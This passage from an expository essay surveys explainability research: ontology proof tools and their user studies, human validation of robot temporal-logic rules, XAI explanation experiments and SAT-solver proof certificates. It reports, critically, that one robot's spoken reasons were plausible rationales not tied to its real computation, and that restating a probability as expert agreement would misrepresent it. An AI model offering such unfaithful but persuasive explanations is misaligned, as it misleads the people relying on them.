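*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes two tools the Dresden group built for producing and displaying these proofs. Evee is a library with plug-ins that add proofs to Protégé, and Evonne is a web application for exploring them.

For ontologies in simpler logics, Evee uses a reasoner called Elk, which outputs the rule applications it used. Evee then picks the smallest proof tree. It can do this efficiently because a tree repeats the derivation of an intermediate result each time the result is used. Finding the smallest proof that can reuse results without repeating their derivations is NP-complete.

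Richer logics need another method, in which Evee starts from a minimal set of premises and eliminates, one at a time, the names that do not occur in the conclusion. For class A, it could first eliminate B and C, which gives A ⊑ ∀r.⊥, or "an A contains nothing". It would then eliminate r, using the axiom that every A contains something, to derive A ⊑ ⊥. This proof also has two steps, but its intermediate result is different and arguably easier to understand.

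Elimination proofs are valid, but they do not record what the reasoner did. One program finds the premise set, and another then constructs a proof of the conclusion from it. This matters little to an ontology's maintainers, who want to know whether the conclusion follows from their axioms, because any valid proof shows that it does. A developer looking for a fault in the reasoner would need the steps it actually took.

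Evee can also produce more detailed proofs for these logics. For 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies, the detailed proofs were on average 90% larger than elimination proofs, but their average step was 10% simpler. Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. In one task, six found the elimination proof easier, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. In another, seven found the steps of an Elk proof easier than those of a compact elimination proof. The participants disagreed about whether a large proof with simple steps is easier than a small one with complex steps. Some valued the overview that a short proof gives, and others thought people would get used to the harder inferences.

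Evonne can also shorten a proof for a particular reader. The user lists terms they already know, and the program hides the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. In *Evonne* (2022), Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues tried this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, using existing vocabularies for groups such as family doctors. It shortened 770 proofs, 91 of them to the conclusion alone. They had not yet tested whether the shorter proofs helped anyone. In a second *Evonne* paper (2023), Méndez, Alrabbaa and colleagues report positive feedback on the tool from 16 logic experts, but this does not show that the experts understood more with it.

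### Studies I to IV

The Dresden group and researchers in Saarbrücken tested how people cope with different presentations of a proof. They expected the best format for a reader to depend on that reader's experience or ability in logic. They wrote all the proofs for the first four studies by hand, partly to keep the versions comparable.

**Study I.** For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) recruited 16 students with basic knowledge of logic. In video calls of about 90 minutes, each student thought aloud while working through four proofs of strange medical conclusions. A short proof and a long one were shown as trees of formulas, and another short proof and long one as English text.

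One of the ontologies implied that cell cultures do not exist. According to its axioms, a cell culture contains only cells, but it is a material object, and every material object contains an atom. That atom would have to be a cell and therefore a compound, but nothing is both an atom and a compound. The short version of the proof takes five steps. The long version takes about twice as many and twice includes the tautology that whatever is both an atom and a cell is both an atom and a cell.

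The students rated the short proofs as easier than the long ones (β = −.29, p < .05), whether they were trees or texts. The format made no significant difference to these ratings. When the students ranked all four versions at the end, with 1 as the easiest, the median rank was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text. The only significant differences between pairs were that the short tree and the short text each ranked as easier than the long text. One student preferred words to a diagram, saying that the redundancy of text helped with making connections and that an intuition for language made inconsistencies easier to spot.

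More experienced students found the proofs easier in general, but experience did not change which format they found easier. With 16 people, the study could have detected only a very strong effect of that kind. A logic expert watched the recordings and scored each student's understanding from 1 to 3, mainly to check that the students had followed the proofs, but there was no test with right and wrong answers. The short versions left out only trivial steps or merged pairs of simple ones, so the result does not mean that readers would like a bare set of premises even more.

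**Study II.** *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) looked for a better way to group people than self-rated experience, which may reflect confidence as much as skill. The researchers gave 101 people recruited online a standard 16-question test of reasoning ability and two sets of logic tasks. Scores on the ability test explained 30% of the variation in scores on the logic tasks. The study did not compare formats.

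Study III compared trees with text. Each of the 173 participants saw an interactive tree, a static tree, an interactive text and a static text, all written in English sentences. In the interactive tree, clicking a statement revealed its premises, while the interactive text appeared one sentence at a time. The proofs used nonsense words such as "woal" and "luxi" because some students in Study I had spotted a doubtful axiom from general knowledge and stopped following the proof. After each proof, participants answered three questions, such as which statement could correctly replace one of the steps.

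Scores and ratings did not differ significantly between the formats overall (p = .206), within the lower-ability group (p = .078), or within the higher-ability group (p = .788). In the final ranking, however, participants preferred trees (χ²(3) = 17.16, p = .001). They ranked the interactive tree above both texts and the static tree above the static text, but these effects were tiny (r = .03 for two of the comparisons and .04 for the third). People with higher ability scores accounted for most of the preference.

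The questions were also far too hard for the participants, who scored an average of 2.36 out of 12. More than 60% of them had never worked with propositional logic. When nearly everyone does badly, any benefit from a better format is hard to detect, so the study is weak evidence that format makes no difference to understanding.

Study IV, the last of the four, used simpler proofs, replaced the nonsense words with letters, and showed each of its 108 participants either trees or texts. The average score was 2.30 out of 6. This time the ability test did not predict the scores (p = .135), so the researchers could not divide people by ability as planned and ran no further tests. In their discussion, they still count Study IV among the studies that found no advantage for either format, but they report no comparison to support this.

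The evidence on understanding therefore comes mainly from Study III. It is further limited by the use of hand-made proofs, which made the comparison fairer. Programs can generate longer and more awkward proofs from real ontologies, and the format might matter more for those.

### Formulas and controlled English

Study III compared two arrangements of English sentences, so it could not show whether sentences are easier than formulas. Study I used formulas only in trees and English only in texts, so any difference between them could have come from the notation or the layout.

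Earlier experiments tested notation more directly. Controlled English is English with a restricted grammar and vocabulary, which lets a program translate each sentence into logic. As Alrabbaa and colleagues report, Tobias Kuhn found in 2013 that people understood statements in controlled English significantly better than similar statements in Manchester syntax, which replaces logical symbols with keywords such as "SubTypeOf" and "DisjointWith". A 2017 experiment by Alharbi and colleagues found that Manchester syntax was no more effective than the symbols. Whole sentences can therefore help readers, but replacing symbols with keywords apparently does little. However, Kuhn tested single statements, and someone who understands every statement in a proof may still not see how they combine.

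English also makes a proof harder to check. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, asked language models to pick the relevant axioms from a list and write a proof. A program could check every step when the axioms were formal but not when they were in English, so for the English versions they measured only how well a model picked the axioms. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, picked axioms almost as well in English as in formulas. Among its correctly formatted answers, the average overlap with the right set was 96% for English and 99.5% for formulas.

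Irrelevant axioms hurt the model's performance far more than English did. With one irrelevant axiom for each relevant one, 80% of the model's correctly formatted formal proofs were entirely right, but with twenty, only 56% were. These results are about models, not human readers, but they show that free English makes it harder for an auditor to have a program verify each step. Fixed templates avoid this problem as long as a program can translate the sentences back into formal logic.

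### Studies V to VIII

*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) continued the series with two studies of missing conclusions and two studies of proofs.

**Study V.** Sometimes the question is why a conclusion does *not* follow. For example, a list of the ingredients of a pizza Margherita does not prove that it is vegetarian unless another axiom rules out further ingredients. A counterexample explains this by describing a situation in which all the axioms are true but the expected conclusion is false. Abduction instead lists statements that would make the conclusion follow if added to the axioms.

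In one task, the axioms were that hunting films show a killing and that films showing violence are for viewers over 16, but no axiom classed killing as violence. The abduction program generated 14 possible additions, including "every killing is violence" and "every dog is violence". Each of the 14 would repair the derivation, but the program could not separate the sensible ones from the rest.

The researchers needed 158 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but only 63 students took part. The average score out of 24 was 21.17 without an explanation, 21.54 with counterexamples and 20.81 with abduction, and the differences were not significant (p = .731). The tasks were so easy that explanations could hardly improve the scores, a ceiling effect that was the reverse of the problem in Study III.

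Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns that a conventional significance test can provide evidence that an effect exists but never that it is absent, and recommends tools such as confidence intervals. For Study V, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.1 to +1.9 points for the benefit of counterexamples over no explanation. Students without an explanation lost only 2.8 points on average, so the data are compatible with counterexamples preventing two thirds of the mistakes or doing slight harm.

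In Study VI, the researchers interviewed 18 regular users of Protégé as they repaired small ontologies with no explanation, with a counterexample and with abduction. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred counterexamples to abduction. These users had a realistic task and knew the software, so their preferences are a better guide to what ontology engineers want than the scores in Study V. The reported results do not show whether the explanations led to better repairs.

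**Study VII.** Evonne hides steps on the assumption that people need less explanation in fields they know. To test this, the researchers invented two fields, one about magical artefacts and one from science fiction. Each participant watched a video covering about half the steps of one proof, which made them an "expert" on it, and saw the other proof as a novice. They clicked to unfold each proof, having been told to click only when necessary, and filled in the gaps in a summary.

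Among the 95 people in the final analysis, the video made no significant difference to the number of clicks (p = .803), the difficulty ratings (p = .224) or the time taken (p = .599). The result was the same for the 80 people who filled every gap correctly. The sample was large enough that the study would probably have detected a medium-sized effect. But a short video about an imaginary field is a poor substitute for years of practice, so the study provides little evidence about how a cardiologist would read a proof about the heart.

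In Study VIII, interviews with seven people who knew some logic and had done the same tasks exposed more problems. Some "experts" unfolded the whole proof because they did not trust what they had learned from the video. The instructions also conflicted, since participants had to study the proof to fill the gaps but were supposed to leave it folded if they could. Participants could also pass the test without opening the proof, by guessing from the wording of the summary. Clicks were therefore a poor measure of how much explanation anyone needed.

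Practice affected speed more than the video did. Across Studies VII and VIII, 77 of 102 people finished their second proof faster than their first, while only 46 were faster on the proof for which they had watched the video. But the seven interviewees tended to rate that proof as slightly easy and the other as slightly difficult. This fits the idea behind Evonne's shortened proofs, though seven people are far too few to confirm it.

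Borgwardt and colleagues now recommend supervised sessions, participants who know the logic, and pilot studies to catch tasks that are too easy or too hard. None of the eight studies compared a full proof with its minimal premise set alone, so they do not show whether the intermediate steps improve understanding.

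## Robots that explain themselves in formulas, numbers and sentences

The description logic experiments asked whether people could follow a finished proof. People who work with a robot also need to predict what it will do, and one way to help them is to show them the rules that limit its movements. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities, such as position and speed, change over time. Here is an invented rule set for a robot that has to cross a grid without getting too close to its opponents:

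```
G[0,30] (distance to nearest opponent > 1)  ∧  F[0,30] (distance to goal < 1)
```

G means "always", F means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and the brackets give the time interval. In English:

> At every step from 0 to 30, the robot is more than one space away from every opponent, and at some step from 0 to 30 it is on the goal.

Each run of the robot also has a robustness score, which *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes as a measure of how strongly the run satisfies the formula. For the first half of this formula, the score is the robot's smallest distance from an opponent, minus 1, so a robot whose closest approach is three spaces scores 2.

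Engineers can write these formulas themselves, or a program can learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes. Researchers often present learned formulas as interpretable because every symbol has a defined meaning and translates into words. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a learned formula whose English translation is just as exact but not much easier to use: either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 in that period and y drops below 10.54 at some point from time 473 to 491.

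### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

If the first interval in the grid rules were [0,20] instead of [0,30], the robot could keep its distance from opponents for 20 steps, pass close to one at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28 without breaking a rule. Validation means checking whether a set of rules guarantees what people want, which includes finding loopholes like this one.

Siu and colleagues tested how well people can judge whether a robot's rules guarantee that it wins a game. The 62 adult participants came mostly from the general public, with some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. In the game, a blue robot had to avoid stationary red robots, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant judged 30 pairings of a rule set with a starting position, choosing whether the rules always led to a win, allowed a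 loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. The rule sets appeared as formulas, decision trees, or English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented.

The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy. The English version translated every symbol, so trouble with the notation cannot fully explain participants' mistakes. Participants still tended to prefer the English, and several said it was closer to natural language. But the English was a literal, line-by-line translation, so the experiment does not show how people would do with a text written to help them, such as one pointing out that the robot may approach its opponents after step 20.

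Participants also leaned towards approval. More often than not, they correctly approved valid rule sets (d = 0.82) and mistakenly approved ones that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a rule set is the worse kind of mistake because it lets a dangerous one through.

Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09). The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong, although greater familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores (ρ = 0.28). Siu and colleagues point out that these experts usually work with formulas at a higher level and may have little practice in checking them by hand. They suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people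 look for ways to break rules, might help more.

These results contradict what researchers in the field routinely claim, that people can interpret temporal logic formulas. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim about their own formulas. Three cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

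### What "until" means

The operators themselves are part of the difficulty. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler related logic that describes the order of events but not measured quantities or clock times. They started the project after a roboticist introducing the logic at a research talk made a mistake that nobody in the audience noticed, although some of them knew the logic. Over two years they surveyed three classes of students (90, 57 and 11 participants) and 29 researchers who had used the logic before.

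The most revealing mistakes involve the operator "until". The formula `Red U Green` means a green light eventually comes on and a red light stays on until then. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 in the last class, showed signs of believing the green light might never come on. Others thought the red light had to go off when the green one came on, which the formula does not require.

The obvious translation, "Red is on until Green is on", corrects neither mistake, because readers can interpret the English "until" in their own way. Greenman and colleagues noticed that a student could copy the formula into English like this without revealing whether they understood it. An accurate template translation can therefore still leave a reader with a false belief about the formula. English keywords in the logic itself also misled some students. The second class used a version that wrote "after"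 for "in the next state", and some students were misled by the word's everyday meaning. The researchers changed it to "next_state", which seemed to help.

Writing formulas was harder than reading them. In the three later rounds, 15% to 24% of translations from formulas into English were wrong, compared with 28% to 47% of translations from English into formulas. The researchers had the lowest error rate in both directions. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, the formula for "if an opponent is near, stop" applies only at the first moment. A person who approves a robot's rules in English therefore relies on someone, or some program, having translated them into formulas correctly.

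### Practice at drawing the robot's path

If people approve bad rules because they stop at the first winning plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, with 55 participants and a simpler game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Participants judged whether each of ten rule sets was valid.

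A control group only answered whether each rule set was valid. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot: three in which it obeyed the rules and won before they could call a rule set valid, or one in which it obeyed the rules and lost before they could call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
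| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three accuracy figures did not differ significantly. All were above the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider them too low for most real uses. They are not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, which had three possible answers and shorter rule sets. The rule sets this time had 43 to 97 symbols. The figures exclude eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud session. This left small groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from drawing.

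Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. But when a rule set was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. Someone can understand the notation well enough to draw three legal, winning paths and still miss a legal path that loses. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and looked for a way the rules would allow it.

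A program could do some of this searching. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs with low robustness scores, which only just satisfy the rules, and showing them to the person checking. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that uses the same score to pick out which of hundreds of simulated robot runs are worth watching. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which plots example behaviours for a formula so that its writer can spot where the formula differs from what they intended. Its users reported that it helped even with a background in logic, but this was not a controlled comparison.

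Both capture-the-flag experiments have an important limit as evidence about derivation records, because their formulas constrain what a robot may do and do not record how it reached a past decision. In the parcel example, participants would have been checking whether any possible parcel could get past rules A to C, whereas the record for parcel 417 covers only that parcel.

In some questions, Greenman and colleagues showed people a formula and one specific sequence of events and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula, which is closer to reading a record. Only 64 of 513 answers from the class of 57 showed a misconception, as did only 4 of 116 from the researchers who took part. The formulas were short and the participants had some training, but the low numbers suggest that checking a rule against one case is much easier than checking it against every possible case.

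### A robot that thinks out loud in numbers

A robot can also explain each move as it makes it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of doing this. The participants were 96 university students taking an AI course and 83 people recruited online with no knowledge of AI or programming. They imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in sentences, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels.

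The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value, so if moving left has a value of 0.8 and moving right 3.1, it moves right. The values do not include the reason for the difference, such as lava on the left.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across both groups, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the announcing robot as for the one that gave numbers. The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above both others on every measure. The other group ranked it significantly above the announcing robot only for friendliness. They preferred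 announcements to numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite. This group therefore mostly preferred words to numbers, whether or not the words included a reason, unlike the auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment, who responded best to rationales.

Both groups read too much into the numbers. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the announcing robot, but judged it more intelligent. Many assumed that they could use the values to find faults, even when they did not know what the values meant. Some people without an AI background took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier discussion of the same study, warns that a company could exploit this trust by displaying manipulated numbers.

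People liked the sentences best, even though they were less faithful than the Q-values, which determined the robot's moves. The sentences came from a separate language-generating model, built to produce plausible reasons as if a person had made the same moves and described their thoughts. Nothing tied those reasons to the robot's calculation. The comparison also put the numbers at a disadvantage, because a display such as "left 0.8, right 3.1" would have been just as faithful and far easier to follow. Ehsan and colleagues measured only people's impressions, so their results do not show whether any of the explanations helped people predict the robot's next move.

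### Eight groups and one set of questions

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2022) measured participants' performance as well as their impressions. They gave 286 people recruited online a series of short stories with multiple-choice questions, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and is allergic to spring flowers. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and in the main part of the study 5 of its 14 suggestions were wrong. Each participant saw one type of explanation or none, then rated how explainable and trustworthy the agent was.

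| Explanation | What participants saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | How the story would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Template sentence | The most relevant detail in the story | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
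| Crowd-sourced | A sentence giving the share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | Only the suggestion | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A table with the probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated probability scores as significantly less explainable than every other type of explanation. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice. The study had about 36 people in each group, so it could easily have missed small differences. People who gave higher explainability ratings answered slightly more questions correctly (ρ = 0.15), but that does not show that the explanations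 helped, because people who found the questions easy may also have found the explanations clear.

Two pairs of conditions presented similar content as a sentence and as a table. The template sentence scored about the same as the table of relevance scores, but the sentence about experts scored 21 points higher than the table of probabilities. The sentence "85% of experts agreed on this answer" gives expert agreement as a reason to believe the answer, while a table with 85% beside the answer does not, though Silva and colleagues treat the two as the same information in different forms. A real system that turned its own probability into that sentence would be misrepresenting the number, and would be rated higher for doing so.

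The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and whenever the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants who saw decision trees reported more agreement with these wrong suggestions than those who saw template sentences or relevance scores. This result rests on a single rating question, and Silva and colleagues treat it as tentative. The differences in reported agreement were not matched by significant differences in behaviour. In five of the eight groups, people on average reported disagreeing with the wrong suggestions, but they were about as likely to accept them as people in the other groups.

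## Solver proofs that only a machine can read

The people who checked the robot's rules tended to approve rule sets that allowed a loss. A program can search for the loophole instead. A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") decides whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) describe how hardware engineers translate a design into constraints and add another, that something goes wrong within a given number of steps. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values describe a bug. If it finds that none exist, the design is safe for that many steps.

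When a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by plugging in the values. An answer of "no solution" is harder to trust, because it gives nothing to plug in and solvers are complicated programs that sometimes give wrong answers. Many solvers therefore also write a proof certificate, a derivation record that a small, trusted program can check step by step.

### Four constraints on two parcels

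Suppose the shipping company has to decide which of parcels 417 and 418 will fly tonight, and its staff have entered four constraints. The variable x stands for "417 flies" and y stands for "418 flies".

```
1.  x or y            at least one of them flies
2.  x or not y        if 418 flies, so does 417
3.  not x or y        if 417 flies, so does 418
4.  not x or not y    they do not both fly
```

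Each line is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. A solver tries out a value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. Here it might try leaving 417 behind, reach a contradiction and add the clause x. The certificate is simply a log of the added clauses:

```
5.  x
6.  (empty clause)
```

To check line 5, the checking program assumes the opposite, that 417 stays behind. Clause 1 then has only one alternative left, that 418 flies, and clause 2 has only one left, that 418 does not fly. These contradict each other, so line 5 follows from the four constraints. Line 6 is a clause with no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. To check it, the program takes line 5 as given, so 417 flies. Clause 3 then requires 418 to fly and clause 4 requires it not to, so the four constraints cannot all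 hold.

The checker only has to find a clause with one alternative left, accept that alternative, and repeat until it reaches a contradiction. This procedure, called unit propagation, is simple enough that people can write their own checkers without knowing how the solver works.

A person would explain that clauses 2 and 3 mean the parcels fly together or not at all, while clauses 1 and 4 mean exactly one of them flies. The certificate includes neither of these observations. Its only intermediate result is that parcel 417 flies, which doesn't help anyone plan tonight's flight. The certificate also omits the premises of each step, which the six-line record for parcel 417 included. Heule and Kullmann explain that this keeps certificates short, since the checker can find suitable premises itself. These may differ from the premises the solver used, so a successful check shows that each clause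 is sound but not how the solver derived it.

### Colouring the numbers up to 7,825

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

For the simpler equation a + b = c, the proof takes only a few lines, and a reader who follows it can see why the result holds. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule starts by colouring 1 red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, 3 must be blue. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So the numbers 1 to 5 can't be coloured red and blue without a solution all in one colour.

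Nobody had found a comparable argument for Pythagorean triples when Heule, Kullmann and Marek, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, settled the question with a SAT solver in 2016. Their encoding has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple produces two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

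```
v3 or v4 or v5                at least one of them is red
not v3 or not v4 or not v5    at least one of them is blue
```

The numbers from 1 to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which produce 18,944 clauses. The solver found valid colourings of the numbers up to 7,824, and anyone can check one in a second. It also found that no valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, so any colouring of all the positive whole numbers will leave some triple in a single colour.

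There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, a figure with 2,356 digits. The researchers first simplified the formula. If a number belongs to only one triple, they could drop that triple, because changing the number's colour can always give the triple two colours without affecting any others. Repeating this removed 2,136 triples. They also chose a colour for the number 2,520, since swapping red and blue throughout turns any valid colouring into another. This choice excludes half of the colourings, so it does not follow from the other clauses. The certificate format, DRAT, allows such a step if the checker can confirm that it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

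The researchers then split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers in each, and the solver split every case further. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the program's standard rule for choosing those numbers. After Heule tuned the rule by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 processor cores.

The proof was almost 200 terabytes. It includes a refutation of each of the million cases and a proof that the cases cover every colouring. Ordinary compression reduced the refutations to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share. The researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte file listing how they divided up the cases. Anyone with the solver can use this file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

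#### What the checkers confirmed

Heule and colleagues checked the proof with their own program, which could itself have contained a bug. Heule later reported that three other checkers, each formally proved correct, had accepted the proof. Two of the three correctness proofs came from independent groups.

A checker can confirm only that the formula has no solution, so somebody still has to make sure that the formula represents the question about triples. If the encoding program had listed a false triple, the checkers could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong problem, just as Bruno's system could correctly solve a puzzle that a language model had miscopied. The risk was small because the encoding program has only 19 lines, and Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp removed most of it in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*. They used Coq, a program for writing and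 checking proofs, to define the colouring problem mathematically and prove that if the formula has no solution, neither does the problem. They also used Coq to produce a program that generates the formula, so nobody has to trust the original encoding program.

The solver's results even give a partial answer to why the colouring fails at 7,825. That number is the largest member of two triples that matter here:

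- 5180² + 5865² = 7825²
- 625² + 7800² = 7825²

In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Whichever colour 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that colour. This argument is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why those four numbers must be coloured this way, and the only known evidence that they must is more output from the solver.

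### Is a fact without a reason worth having?

Heule and colleagues write that, to a human, proofs like theirs are "a giant heap of random information". Heule argues that such proofs are still useful. He imagines two designs for a safety-critical system, one that a solver can prove safe and one that no available method can prove safe. Anyone would choose the first, he says, even without knowing why it is safe.

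The usual reply is that a certificate shows that something is true without explaining why. Kullmann accepted this about his own result in Nature's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016), saying that the solution gives no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible. The article also raises the objection that a proof based on theory is better than a computer working through cases if mathematicians are trying to increase human understanding.

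Heule's example is convincing for a buyer choosing between two finished designs. But an engineer who later wants to change the safe design needs to know what its safety depends on, and the certificate gives only limited help. Heule and Kullmann point out that a checker can report which of the original clauses the proof used. For hardware this is often a small set, which shows that large parts of the circuit were irrelevant to the result. Colouring problems like the one about triples tend to need a large share of their clauses, so listing them offers little insight.

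Heule also suggested in his article on the proof that every proof of the result might be at least a terabyte long. This turned out to be wrong for the general question. In September 2026, Leng published *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, which gives a proof a few pages long that ChatGPT 6.0 Astra had found. Leng had first asked the model about any finite number of colours. After ten hours it had neither a proof nor a disproof, so he asked for a new proof for two colours.

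The main idea of Leng's proof fits in a paragraph. Red counts as +1 and blue as −1, and each triple's score is the sum of the products of its three pairs. A triple with both colours scores −1, and a triple with one colour scores 3. If every triple had both colours, the average score over any collection of triples would be −1. Leng's proof constructs averages that approach a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Confirming that the averages approach a sum of squares takes advanced mathematics, but a reader who takes this on trust can still see where the contradiction comes from.

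*An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) followed within the month with a different, seven-page proof that needs neither lengthy computation nor difficult analysis. According to *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (Xiao, 2026), this proof uses linear algebra and counting, and the question is still open for three or more colours.

These proofs show that a triple of one colour must exist somewhere, but the only evidence that the exact boundary is 7,825 is still the 200-terabyte certificate. Heule and Kullmann wrote in 2017 that even if somebody found a short proof of the general result, one for the exact number was unlikely. Both sides of the argument were partly right. The certificate settled the question ten years before anyone had a readable proof, but the lack of one in 2016 did not mean that none existed.

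### Turning a certificate into steps for people

Most unsolvable problems that people encounter are smaller, such as a work schedule that can't be met, and people want to know which of their requirements conflict. Their software can give them a minimal set of conflicting constraints, the counterpart of the minimal premise sets in description logic. But this set can be large, and it doesn't show why the constraints conflict. A step-wise explanation does, by deriving one simple fact at a time, such as "this task starts by time 3", from a few of the user's constraints and the facts already established.

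Finding good steps from scratch is slow, because the program has to solve many hard problems for every step. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, start from the solver's certificate instead. One of their examples has four tasks, each of which must start at a time from 0 to 6:

- Tasks a (3 hours) and c (4 hours) share machine 1.
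- Tasks b (4 hours) and d (5 hours) share machine 2.
- Task a must finish before b starts.
- Task c must finish before d starts.

(The original example has no unit of time; hours make it easier to read.)

No schedule meets all of these requirements. The solver's proof takes 14 lines, and with letters standing for start times, one of them is:

```
x1 ≥ 1  or  a ≥ 4  or  c ≤ −1
```

This line is hard for a planner to use. The software added the variable x1 to the planner's problem to record whether a comes before c, because in this example the solver has no built-in rule for tasks that share a machine. The line is also a list of three alternatives. That suits a solver, which can reuse the clause in many later steps, but a person has to keep all three in mind.

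To convert the proof, the program deletes every line whose conclusion mentions an invented variable. Any later line that used a deleted conclusion now uses that conclusion's premises instead, so the proof remains valid. The program then replaces the solver's internal constraints with the ones the user wrote. Next, it works back from the contradiction and removes lines that nothing later depends on. Finally, it deletes conclusions that involve more than one of the user's variables, again passing on their premises, and merges steps that have the same premises.

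This reduces the 14 lines to five. The program can also minimise the premises of each step, either by dropping unnecessary ones (local minimisation) or by choosing afresh from all the user's constraints and all earlier facts (global minimisation). In the example, global minimisation leaves three steps:

| Step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a must finish before b starts | a starts at 3 or earlier |
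| 2 | Step 1; a and c cannot overlap | c starts at 3 or later |
| 3 | Step 2; c must finish before d starts | Contradiction |

The program stops at the steps, but they are easy to put into sentences:

> Task b has to start by 6, so a has to start by 3. Task c takes four hours, so it can't fit before a and has to wait until a finishes, at 3 at the earliest. Then c finishes at 7 or later, which is too late for d to start by 6.

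The two tasks on machine 2 never conflict in this argument. Minimisation removed two correct but unnecessary facts from the five-step version, one about b and one about d.

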